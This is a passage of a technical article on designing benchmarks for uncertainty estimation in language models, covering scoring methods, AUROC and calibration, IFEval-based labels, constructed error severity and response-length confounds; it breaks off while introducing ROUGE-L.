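# Designing benchmarks for language-model uncertainty estimation: controlled difficulty levels and naturally generated responses

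## What is tested when a language model's uncertainty is evaluated?

Uncertainty estimation for language models means assigning a number to a model's response that tracks how likely the response is to be wrong. Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their wrong responses often read as smoothly as their right ones. A number that distinguished the two would let a system withhold a doubtful answer, check it against an outside source, route the prompt to a stronger model or refer the case to a human expert. An uncertainty method is any procedure that assigns a response such a number. Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 of these methods in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* and found that none performed best in every setting.

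### The parts of a test

Testing an uncertainty method requires a prompt, a response, a label marking the response as correct or wrong, the method's score for the response, and a measure of how well scores and labels agree. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a prompt for a software engineer's resume that must contain at least five placeholders in square brackets. A model writes the resume, and a short program counts the placeholders and labels the response. The uncertainty method assigns a score without access to the label. After a few hundred responses, the tester calculates a single statistic for how closely the scores match the labels.

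The quality of a model's uncertainty scores is separate from its accuracy. The scores can be excellent even if the model fails half its prompts, as long as they indicate more uncertainty on that half. They can also be useless for identifying failures when the model fails only one prompt in fifty.

Some methods output confidence, where higher is better, and others output uncertainty, where higher is worse. Reversing the scale converts one into the other. Wang and Zhang also distinguish confidence scores C(x, y), which apply to a prompt x and a particular response y, from some uncertainty scores, U(x), which describe only how unstable the model's output is for the prompt. This distinction matters more for test-set design because if a test set pairs one prompt with a correct and a wrong response, U(x) is identical for both.

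### How the methods compute a score

The simplest methods use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of the response. Write the response as y₁, …, y_T. The sequence probability is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token after the prompt and all earlier tokens. Perplexity takes the same factors and averages over them:

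$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right).$$

For a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the sequence probability is 0.36 and the perplexity is about 1.41. High sequence probability is treated as confidence, and high perplexity as uncertainty. Each further token lowers the sequence probability but does not necessarily raise the perplexity, which averages over tokens, so the two measures can rank the same responses differently. Papers report these measures in different forms. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) reports the negative logarithm of the sequence probability and omits the exponential from perplexity, which changes the numbers but not how each measure ranks the responses.

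Mean token entropy looks beyond the token that the model actually wrote, to the whole distribution from which it came. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed it for judging translations, on the ground that the probability of the top token tends to be overconfident. The formula averages the entropy over all positions,

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

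with V the model's vocabulary. An even split between two candidate tokens contributes 0.69 at its position, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 only 0.33. Heo and colleagues use all three measures, although two formulas in their paper depart from the standard ones: the expression for sequence probability has a minus sign that turns it into its own reciprocal, and the expression for entropy lacks the sum over the vocabulary. Their verbal account of sequence probability, in which longer responses generally have lower values, fits the standard definition.

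These quantities measure how expected the wording is. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that a model's token distribution mixes several sorts of uncertainty, including uncertainty about phrasing that is unrelated to whether the content is right. A resume in stock phrases with three placeholders may well be more probable per token than an unusual one with five. The measures also require token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Vashurin and colleagues call methods that need a model's internals white-box and methods that need only its text black-box.

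Verbalized confidence is a black-box method in which the tester shows the model a prompt and a response and asks for a number. Goloburda and colleagues ask for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct. Heo and colleagues ask for an integer from 0 to 9. They describe it as the model's perceived likelihood that the response follows the instructions, but in the prompt in their appendix they ask for an "overall score" of the output, with higher numbers for "better overall performance". Under that wording, a model could reasonably give an 8 to a well-written resume that has too few placeholders. Wang and Zhang caution that a verbalized number may reflect a communication style learned in training more than anything about the answer.

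The method p(true) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study at the AI company Anthropic. The model receives a question, a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and the score is the probability that it assigns to the first option as the next token. Heo and colleagues changed the options to "Follow instructions" and "Not follow instructions" and took p(A) as the score. Some probability always goes to tokens other than A and B, and the normalized form removes its influence:

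$$\frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}.$$

Normalizing p(true) can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose the first response gets p(A) = 0.30 and p(B) = 0.10, and the second gets 0.40 for each. The second response has the higher plain p(true) (0.40 versus 0.30), but the first has the higher normalized score (0.75 versus 0.50).

Sampling-based methods have the model answer the same prompt several times and measure how far the answers diverge. The best known is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one cluster; two answers share a cluster when each entails the other. In the version that needs no token probabilities, the score is

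$$SE = -\sum_{k} \frac{|C_k|}{M}\,\log \frac{|C_k|}{M},$$

where |C_k| is the number of answers in cluster k and M the number of samples. If seven of ten answers name one drug target and three name another, the score is 0.61; if all ten agree, it is 0. Agreement is no guarantee of truth. An error that the model repeats on every attempt, such as a common misconception in its training data, gets the score of a certain answer.

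Heo and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their comparison because responses can differ in meaning without failing the task. For example, "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" may both obey the same instruction. This is a sound reason, but results from Goloburda and colleagues suggest that other methods have trouble too. They compared questions that have a single right answer with questions that accept any of several, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when an uncertainty score is no better than chance at picking out responses to discard and 1 when it picks them perfectly. On the second kind of question, semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429 and sequence probability fell about as far, from 0.580 to 0.417. Verbalized confidence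 fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262. These questions have short factual answers, unlike a request for a resume, but a prompt that many texts would satisfy seems to be hard for every family of methods, which weakens the case for excluding only the sampling-based one.

A linear probe works on the model's internal states, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. The researcher collects responses with known labels, records the vector h at a chosen layer, and fits weights w and an offset b so that

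$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b)$$

predicts the label, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Heo and colleagues trained probes at three depths of each model on 70% of the data and tested them on the remaining 30%. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it can pick up any property that separates correct from wrong responses in that particular collection. A property of this sort, other than the error under test, is a confound. The skill may not travel. Farquhar and colleagues included a classifier on hidden states among their baselines and found that its performance deteriorated when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

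### AUROC

To compare methods with such different scales, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible cut-off, the share of correct responses that score above it against the share of wrong responses that do. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For n₊ correct and n₋ wrong responses,

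$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}\,n_{-}} \sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right),$$

which is a count of pairs in the right order, with half a point for a tie.

Suppose a model gives three correct responses with confidences of 9, 8 and 6, and two wrong responses with confidences of 7 and 5. Pairing each correct response with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct response has the higher confidence in every pair except 6 and 7, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the third correct response had a confidence of 7 instead of 6, that pair would be tied and count as half, raising AUROC to 5.5/6, or 0.92. Ties are common when a model can choose from only ten integers and mostly uses two or three of them.

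Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that wrong responses tend to get higher confidence than correct ones. Sometimes this is the tester's mistake. Perplexity rises with uncertainty, so a tester who forgets to reverse it will report 0.3 instead of 0.7. But a correct computation can also produce low values. For LLaMA-2-chat-7B, on instructions about placeholders and postscripts, Heo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.25 for perplexity, which means that the wrong response looked better in three out of four pairs of a correct and a wrong response. This estimate is shaky because the model followed 85% of those instructions, leaving few wrong responses. Reversing the scale would give 0.75, but a tester who reverses it after seeing the labels has used the labels to build the method. The improvement also would not carry over to keyword instructions, where the same model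 and method score 0.48, about chance.

Across 30 combinations of model and question-answering task, Farquhar and colleagues obtained average scores of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for p(true) and 0.687 for the classifier on hidden states. A useful method can therefore still put about one pair in five in the wrong order on factual questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank correct responses above wrong ones. It takes no account of the numbers themselves: multiply every confidence by one half and the AUROC stays the same. Calibration concerns the numbers. A method is calibrated if, among the responses to which it assigns 0.8, about 80% are correct, and likewise for every other value. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measure the shortfall by sorting N responses into bins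 by confidence and computing

$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mu_b\right)^2},$$

the root-mean-square calibration error, in which n_b is the number of responses in a bin, acc_b the fraction of them that are correct and μ_b their mean confidence.

Matta and colleagues argue that calibration alone cannot be the criterion for judging an uncertainty method. Their simplest argument uses a method that outputs the same number for every response. Suppose a model gets 70% of its prompts right and the method always outputs 0.7. All responses then fall in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the calibration error is zero. But the method is useless for deciding which responses to trust, because every correct response ties with every wrong one, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

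Their other objection bears directly on how researchers build test sets. Calibration depends on both the method and the collection of responses, and whoever assembles the collection decides what share of it is wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 responses, 80 of them correct. A method assigns 0.9 to 80 responses, of which 72 are correct, and 0.4 to the other 20, of which 8 are correct. The method is perfectly calibrated on this collection. A designer who wants equal numbers of correct and wrong responses then adds 60 wrong ones, with the same mix of scores as the original 20 wrong ones. The fraction correct falls from 90% to 69% among responses that score 0.9, and from 40% to 14% among those that score 0.4. The method now looks badly overconfident, though it hasn't changed. AUROC stays at 0.75 because it compares one correct response with one wrong response at a time, so the number of each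 doesn't affect it.

Measures that combine calibration and discrimination have the same problem. One is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Kadavath and colleagues note that their small models had low (good) Brier scores on a set of programming problems because nearly all of their programs were wrong, and a method that always outputs a confidence near zero does well on such a set.

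Experiments also show that calibration can improve much more than the separation of correct from wrong responses, as happened when Kadavath and colleagues put worked examples into the prompt for p(true). Perplexity and token entropy are not on a scale from 0 to 1, so calibration does not apply to them until someone fits a conversion. One conversion in Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark sorts held-out responses into bins by raw score and uses each bin's average quality as the confidence. A user who wants to read a score as a percentage needs such a conversion. AUROC, which Heo and colleagues report, is the safer measure for comparing methods on a set where the designer chooses the share of wrong responses.

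### IFEval and labels from a program

All of these measures depend on correct labels. For factual questions, researchers compare the answer with a reference, often using a second language model. An instruction such as "write with a funny tone" has no reference answer, and reasonable readers disagree about whether a response follows it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using only verifiable instructions, which a simple program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, contains 541 prompts that draw on 25 types of instruction, such as including certain keywords, writing at least a certain number of words, using no commas, or putting the whole output in JSON format.

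Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by adding one to three randomly selected instructions to a base prompt. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts for variety, then checked and edited each prompt by hand. Heo and colleagues split each prompt into a task, such as writing a resume or a summary, and an instruction that constrains how to write it. The label depends only on whether the response follows the instruction, so a bad resume with the required five placeholders is correct and an excellent one with four is wrong. Task quality refers to how well the response otherwise does the job.

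Unlike a human or model judge, a program makes mistakes that do not depend on how persuasive a response is, and anyone can reproduce its verdicts. Heo and colleagues chose IFEval for this reason. If a model assigned the labels, its errors would mix with those of the uncertainty method, and a low AUROC could come from either. How much this matters depends on the material. Goloburda and colleagues had GPT-5 grade short answers and compared a sample of its verdicts with a human annotator's; the two agreed in at least 98% of cases. A judge that accurate adds little noise, but a program is better suited to checking whether a long text contains exactly the required number of sentences.

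The checking programs sometimes make mistakes in edge cases. If the instruction is to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text match fails because of the asterisks used for bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a loose criterion, which also accepts a response if an altered version passes, for example with the formatting marks or the first line removed. This criterion accepts some correct responses that the strict one rejects, but also some wrong ones, since deleting a line can bring a text under a word limit that it had exceeded. GPT-4 followed every instruction on 76.9% of prompts under the strict criterion and 79.3% under the loose one, while the smaller PaLM 2 S did so on 43.1% and 47.0%. A few labels in every hundred therefore depend on the criterion, which is tolerable for an average over the whole benchmark but less so for a single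 instruction type with a handful of wrong responses.

These labels are limited to instructions that a program can check, and most of what people ask of a language model has no such program. A method that detects missing keywords may not detect when a response violates a vaguer request. Heo and colleagues accept this restriction for a first study and list the narrow range of instructions among its limitations.

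### Constructing responses or collecting them

A researcher who has prompts and a checker must still decide where the responses come from. The obvious choice is to give the prompts to a model and keep whatever it writes. These natural responses contain the errors that models really make. Heo and colleagues tested six methods this way on four open models from 2023 and 2024, and the average AUROC for each pairing of model and method was between 0.43 and 0.61.

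Results this close to chance could be due to the responses rather than the methods. In the worked example above, AUROC was 0.83. Replacing the wrong response that scored 5 with another wrong one that scores 8, and changing nothing else, lowers it to 0.58. Which wrong responses are in the set can matter as much as the method, and researchers who use natural responses don't control which ones they get. Heo and colleagues found that wrong natural responses differed from correct ones in length, that task quality affected the scores, and that some models made obvious errors where others made slight ones.

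The alternative is to write or edit responses so that each is either correct or contains a chosen error. The designer can then keep length and task quality roughly constant and decide how severe the errors are. This makes a high AUROC easier to interpret, but the score only measures how well the uncertainty estimate detects constructed errors, and a model may make different errors when it generates its own responses.

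## How are correct, fully wrong and subtly off-target responses built?

The severity of an error is how far a response departs from what the instruction required. A response that ignores an instruction altogether should be easier for an uncertainty method to detect than a near miss, such as a résumé that lacks one of five required placeholders. Unless severity is held constant, a comparison between two models may partly reflect differences in how severe their errors are.

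Heo and colleagues looked for this problem by having GPT-4 score how well each natural response followed its instruction. A wide gap between the average scores of correct and wrong responses would suggest that the errors were blatant rather than subtle. The gap was 1.11 points for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.54 for LLaMA-2-7B, so the smaller model's errors seem to have been subtler.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores had standard deviations near 3. The gaps are only about 0.37 standard deviations for the larger model and 0.18 for the smaller. If the scores followed a bell curve, GPT-4 would have scored the correct response higher in only about 60% and 55% of pairs, respectively. Either most of the errors were slight or GPT-4 missed many of them. A judge that doesn't count sentences will score a nine-sentence text like a ten-sentence one, and perhaps a six-sentence text too.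 The contrast between the models is also uncertain. With 200 correct and 200 wrong responses per model, each gap would have a standard error of 0.3, and the difference of 0.57 between the gaps would be only 1.3 times its standard error. The case for fixing severity doesn't depend on these scores, though, because it follows from the definition of AUROC.

### How the mix of errors determines AUROC

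Take a fixed set of correct responses. For each wrong response j, let a_j be the share of correct responses that have a higher confidence, with a tie counting half. AUROC is the average of a_j over all wrong responses. Now sort the wrong responses by severity, let π_k be the share at level k, and let AUROC_k be the result of testing the same correct responses against the errors at that level alone. An average over everything is the weighted average of the group averages, so

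$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_{k} \pi_k \,\mathrm{AUROC}_k, \qquad \sum_k \pi_k = 1.$$

When both types of error are compared with the same correct responses, a method's overall AUROC is exactly the average of its AUROCs on each type, weighted by that type's share of the errors. This holds for any method and any distribution of scores. Suppose a method has an AUROC of 0.71 on fully wrong responses and 0.56 on subtly off-target ones. If 30% of the errors are subtle, its overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.665. If 80% are subtle, it falls to 0.59, although the method detects each type of error just as well as before.

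The share of subtle errors can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose the method does better at both levels on a second model, with an AUROC of 0.75 on fully wrong responses and 0.60 on subtly wrong ones, but 80% of this model's errors are subtle. The method's overall AUROC on this model is then 0.63, below the 0.665 it gets on the first model when 30% of errors are subtle. A reader who saw only the two overall figures would conclude that the method works worse on the second model.

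Comparisons between methods on a single model are safer, because every method is scored on the same errors. A method with a higher AUROC at both levels also has a higher overall AUROC. But if one method scores 0.80 on fully wrong responses and 0.50 on subtle errors, and another scores 0.66 and 0.58, the first has the higher overall AUROC only if fewer than about 64% of the errors are subtle.

The weights π_k depend on the model and the prompts when responses are natural, but the designer chooses them when responses are constructed. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of research on detecting hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported), makes the same point about benchmarks in general. Natural errors vary in rate and form from model to model, while a synthetic set reflects the procedure that produced it. Results reported separately for each severity level do not depend on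 the weights.

### The Controlled set

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that most hallucination benchmarks already use language models to write their wrong responses. One of them, HaluEval, contains 35,000 samples written by ChatGPT. The paper also reports that well-known collections of natural outputs lack controlled pairs of right and wrong responses made to be compared.

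Another practical reason to construct instruction-following errors is that natural ones can be scarce. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 reached 95.9% accuracy on IFEval. At that rate, collecting one natural response for each of the 541 prompts yields only about 22 wrong ones, too few to divide by severity.

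Heo and colleagues used GPT-4 to construct the responses in what they call the Controlled version of the benchmark. GPT-4 first wrote a response that followed the instruction. In a further request, they showed it this response along with the instruction's type and parameters, such as the number of placeholders, and asked for a response of similar length that failed the instruction. If the instruction called for ten placeholders, the subtly off-target response was meant to contain eight and the fully wrong one two. The correct response gave GPT-4 a text to stay close to, and the parameters specified which threshold to miss. They also filtered for task quality.

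The resulting set has 429 correct, 411 fully wrong and 381 subtly off-target responses. Heo and colleagues compare the correct responses with the fully wrong ones in a condition called Controlled-Easy and with the subtly off-target ones in Controlled-Hard. They call the condition with natural responses Realistic. Because both Controlled conditions use the same correct responses, a method's score on the pooled data is exactly the weighted average of its scores on the two conditions. For example, a method that scored 0.71 on Controlled-Easy and 0.56 on Controlled-Hard would score 0.64 with all 792 wrong responses pooled.

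However, the two conditions don't contain the same mix of instructions. For instructions to answer in a particular language, the set has 27 correct, 28 fully wrong and 14 subtly off-target responses. Language errors therefore make up 6.8% of the wrong responses in Controlled-Easy and 3.7% in Controlled-Hard. The imbalance is small, but a method's drop from one condition to the other could come partly from the change in instructions. Comparing the conditions only on prompts for which all three versions remain would prevent this, but would leave less data.

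A more serious concern is that some labels may be wrong. Heo and colleagues prompt GPT-4 for responses that IFEval's checking functions would reject, but they do not report running those functions on what it wrote. GPT-4 failed nearly a quarter of the prompts in Zhou and colleagues' original test, so some responses labelled correct may fail the checks, and some labelled wrong may pass them by accident.

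The likely effect is easy to work out. Let a be the share of supposedly correct responses that actually fail and b the share of supposedly wrong responses that actually comply. If mislabelled responses get the same scores as others of their true class, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

With 10% of each class mislabelled, a true AUROC of 0.71 appears as 0.67 and a true 0.56 as 0.55. Label errors of this size pull results towards chance but don't change the overall conclusions. However, they are probably more common among subtly off-target responses. If the instruction asks for at least ten placeholders, a response meant to have eight becomes correct with two extra, while a response meant to have two would need eight extra. Part of any gap between Controlled-Easy and Controlled-Hard could therefore reflect worse labels. Running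 IFEval's programs on the constructed responses would settle this, and would also show exactly how far each response falls short when the instruction involves a count.

Dong and colleagues show a more thorough way to check generated material. They used a language model to write new variants of IFEval's prompts and a second model to look for flawed variants, with the source code of the checking functions included in its prompt. To test the second model, they had the first deliberately introduce errors into 900 cases, and the second caught 898. They designed it to flag too much rather than too little, which suits a benchmark where a wrong label does more harm than a discarded case.

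The Controlled procedure also introduces a difference between the two classes that is unrelated to the instruction, because GPT-4 writes the correct response from the prompt but produces the wrong one by rewriting an existing text. Rewriting may leave traces, such as stiffer phrasing, that a linear probe could detect. A tester could check for this by having GPT-4 rewrite the correct responses without breaking the instruction, then measuring how well each method separates the rewrites from the originals. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean the method is not detecting the rewriting.

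### A résumé with missing keywords

Heo and colleagues give example responses to a prompt asking for a refinery operator's résumé that includes certain keywords. The correct response includes the keywords, and the fully wrong one omits them. On a quick reading, the two résumés look otherwise equivalent, as the design requires.

The fully wrong résumé is also shorter than the correct one and lists 10 years of experience instead of 5. If a method gives the correct version higher confidence, the missing keywords could explain this, but so could the length or the probability the model assigns to a refinery operator having 5 or 10 years of experience. The extra years could also raise confidence in the wrong version, since a model that gives an overall score might score the more experienced applicant higher.

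Of these two differences, length is the bigger concern across a whole set. Leaving material out tends to shorten a text, so the length difference can recur in the same direction. A changed detail, such as the years of experience, will favour the correct response in some pairs and the wrong one in others, so much of its effect should average out over some 400 responses. One example isn't enough to tell how often either difference occurs.

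The differences arise because GPT-4 writes a complete new résumé. Replacing only the required keywords with synonyms would produce a much closer pair, but also a different kind of error, because the résumé would still cover the topics the keywords stand for. A new résumé written without the keywords may not mention those topics at all. The more closely a wrong response matches a correct one, the smaller the error a method has to detect, so it is hard to combine close matching with severe errors.

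### What counts as subtle

For instructions that specify a number, the obvious scale is the relative shortfall. If an instruction asks for ten placeholders, a response with eight has a shortfall of 20%, and one with two has a shortfall of 80%. A designer can apply this scale to keywords, placeholders, sentences and words, but some levels are impossible when the required number is small. A response either contains a single required keyword or doesn't, and when two are required, the only partial failure is a shortfall of 50%. A single "subtly off-target" label will then cover misses of quite different sizes.

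Some shortfalls are also easier to notice than others of the same proportion. A text with four paragraphs instead of five and a text with 240 words instead of 300 both fall 20% short, but a reader sees the missing paragraph at a glance, while hardly anyone notices the missing words. Upper limits add another difficulty, because a text can exceed a limit of 100 words by 10 words or by 1,000.

Models are erratic around such thresholds. Dong and colleagues turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates and varied the required word count from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, with "at least", "at most" and "around", producing 10,944 prompts. One model, Qwen3-8B, was highly sensitive to the number, especially with "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though the looser limit should be easier to meet. The experiment tested writing responses rather than scoring them,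 but if a trivial change in the prompt determines whether a response passes, a correct response and a near miss may come from almost the same process. It is unclear how well a method that measures the model's uncertainty could separate them.

Many instructions have no number to adjust. Dong and colleagues distinguish configurable constraints, such as a word count, from non-configurable ones, such as a requirement to use JSON, a structured data format. They could not vary the non-configurable constraints, so they varied the task around them. Varying the severity of an error is difficult for the same reason. A JSON object without its closing bracket and an essay with no JSON in it are both invalid. The first looks like a near miss to a reader, but the checking program rejects both, and software that expects JSON can use neither.

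An instruction to use no commas is just as awkward. The program rejects a text for even one comma, so a designer has to define severity by the number of violations, with one comma as subtly off-target and thirty as fully wrong. A single comma will barely affect the average token probability. But English prose normally contains commas, so a method based on token probabilities may well find the fully wrong response more probable than the correct one. The supposedly easy level, telling fully wrong responses from correct ones, would then be no easier for such a method than the subtle level, and could produce an AUROC below 0.5.

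For an instruction to answer in German, a partial failure might be a response that is mostly in German but contains a paragraph in English. Such a response meets most of the requirement, but the switch in language is very easy to notice. Consistent with this, linear probes in Heo and colleagues' experiments reach an AUROC of up to 0.97 on subtly off-target language errors. Responses with these errors are also longer on average than the correct ones, which gives a probe another cue.

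The AUROC of 0.97 comes from very few responses. The set has 27 correct and 14 subtly off-target responses for this instruction, and Heo and colleagues held out 30% for testing, or roughly eight correct and four subtly off-target. With about 32 pairs to compare, an AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to one pair in the wrong order. It is also the highest of several such results. The probes probably detect these errors well, but the exact value is unreliable.

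Language errors distort the overall AUROC for Controlled-Hard only slightly. They are 14 of the 381 wrong responses, so a method that scored 0.56 on everything else and ranked every language error below every correct response would reach only 0.576. The distortion is greater if other all-or-nothing instructions behave the same way. A designer can check this by reporting results for each instruction type, as Heo and colleagues do for the probes, although many types will then have too few responses for a firm estimate.

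### Other ways to set severity

Editing a correct text as little as possible best keeps everything except the error the same. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to create false claims in scientific peer reviews. It took human-written reviews from two machine-learning conferences, split them into sentences and tagged each sentence by its role, such as commenting on a paper's novelty or evaluation. Its error taxonomy had 265 entries under nine headings, including wrong numbers, wrong entities and overgeneralization. A language model then rewrote individual sentences to introduce a specified error, but only where that error fitted. For example, only a sentence containing a number could be given a wrong number. A final check discarded any rewritten sentence that still meant the same as the original.

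That check compares the new sentence with the old one, not with the paper under review. If a reviewer wrote that a paper lacks a comparison with one baseline and the edit names a different baseline, the meaning has changed, but the new claim may also be true. The original sentence can also be unreliable, since Lin and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers make unsupported statements. They kept only reviews that closely agreed with the meta-review, the summary that accompanies a conference's decision. They call this a heuristic because a meta-review is not a factual reference either.

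Responses are easier to verify in instruction-following tasks, because a program can confirm that an edited text has eight placeholders, while no equally simple check can confirm that a claim about a paper is false. However, HalluPeer's editing leaves the surrounding text unchanged, which GPT-4's rewriting in the Controlled set does not guarantee. HalluPeer's edited sentences are still machine-written and appear in reviews written by people, so a detector could find them by their style. Lin and colleagues report robust results with other generators, which is evidence against a cue specific to one model, but a detector could still rely on a cue common to machine-written text.

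The taxonomy specifies the type of error but not its severity. For example, a wrong-number error can change 3.1 to 3.2 or to 31. The rest of the text also dilutes the effect of small edits. If an edit lowers the log-probability of five tokens by 3 each, the average log-probability falls by 0.5 in a 30-token response but by only 0.05 in a 300-token response, and ordinary differences in wording could easily outweigh the smaller drop. For any method that averages over tokens, severity therefore depends on the length of the response as well as on the error.

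HalluPeer's results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Lin and colleagues measured detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect classification. Four existing hallucination detectors scored at most 0.03 when judging whole reviews, and one did slightly better on single sentences. The best of three prompting strategies for a language-model judge reached 0.61 on single sentences. Lin and colleagues attribute the detectors' failure mainly to training on simpler material than technical reviews, so dilution is at most part of the explanation.

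Severity can also be measured by the number of instructions that a response violates. Of the available scales, this one takes the least work, because the checking programs provide the count for both natural and constructed responses. But it is crude, because one missing keyword counts as much as an entire text in the wrong language, and prompts with a single instruction have no degrees of severity.

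Graded errors could also be produced by keeping the response and changing the requirement. Dong and colleagues created variants of IFEval's prompts to collect new responses, changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words" and adjusting the checker to match. The same kind of change could be used with an existing response. A 450-word blog post is correct if the prompt asks for at least 400 words, narrowly wrong if it asks for at least 460, and fully wrong if it asks for at least 1,000. Length and task quality are identical in all three cases because the text is identical. The design only works for numerical requirements. It also compares different prompts, so a method that scores the prompt rather than the response would be estimating something different in each case.

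The remaining option is to let a judge grade the errors. *MedHallu* (2025) applies graded difficulty to medical questions, with 10,000 samples whose generated wrong answers are labeled easy, medium or hard in roughly equal numbers. The types of error are unevenly represented, with misinterpretation of the question accounting for 76% of the set and fabricated evidence for 0.5%, or about 50 answers. Spread over three levels, those 50 leave fewer than 20 each, so the set can hardly show whether difficulty means the same thing for fabricated evidence as for a misread question.

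Using a language model as the judge can be circular. If "subtle" means that a model failed to notice the error, then uncertainty methods that rely on similar models will do badly on subtle errors by definition. Human graders avoid this problem, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes human-verified labels and naturally produced model errors among seven properties of a good benchmark. But it also favours long tasks in which even experts cannot quickly spot a hallucination, which makes human grading slow and expensive. If an instruction involves a count, a program can measure the shortfall exactly and at almost no cost. Human graders are more useful for requirements such as language or format, where someone has to decide whether a half-right response is closer to correct or to fully wrong.

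## How can a benchmark stop response length from deciding the result?

In Heo and colleagues' example, the fully wrong résumé is shorter than the correct one, so a method could rank the pair correctly just by preferring longer texts. A length-only baseline, which scores each response only by its number of tokens, shows how well that preference would perform on a whole test set. If the baseline's AUROC is well above or below 0.5, correct and wrong responses differ in length, and any uncertainty method whose scores depend on length will gain or lose from that difference.

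### Length in the scores

Sequence probability depends on length by construction. If a response's tokens have an average log-probability of -0.5, their log-probabilities add up to -50 for 100 tokens and -100 for 200 tokens. The longer response therefore looks far less certain, even though its tokens were just as predictable to the model on average. Perplexity is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, for both.

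Even small differences in length affect a response's total log-probability. A 216-token response with an average of -0.5 per token has a total of -108. A 236-token response has a higher total only if its average is above -0.458. If wrong responses tend to be longer, sequence probability may seem to detect errors when it is only reflecting length, and if they tend to be shorter, its AUROC can fall below 0.5.

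Perplexity and mean token entropy still depend on response length, even though they average over tokens. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B translate sentences, summarize news articles and solve school mathematics problems, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. They fitted a straight line to each method's scores as a function of response length. For sequence probability, uncertainty rose with length. Averaging reversed the trend, so uncertainty fell with length for perplexity and mean token entropy, and the slope was statistically significant in the vast majority of cases.

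A likely reason is that tokens are harder to predict at the start of a text than later, when the topic and phrasing are settled. If the first 20 tokens have an average log-probability of -1.5 and all later ones average -0.4, the overall average is -0.62 for 100 tokens and -0.51 for 200. Perplexity then falls from 1.86 to 1.67 without any change in the model's uncertainty about the content. When wrong responses are longer, the length difference therefore makes sequence probability look better than it is and perplexity look worse.

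The direction of the drift varies, however. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detection in question answering, reports that perplexity and response length have a correlation of 0.84 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and -0.42 for Mistral 7B. The positive value for Llama is the opposite of what Vashurin and colleagues found with the base version of the same model on longer tasks. A correction fitted on one model and task could therefore increase length bias on another.

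Methods that don't obviously involve length can also depend on it. Some versions of semantic entropy may do so because they weight each cluster of answers by its sequence probability. EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal states vary between sampled answers, correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral in the same study.

### Length in the labels

Length can also affect which responses count as wrong. Question-answering benchmarks often label an answer right or wrong by its word overlap with a reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words and the share of the reference's words that belong to this sequence.

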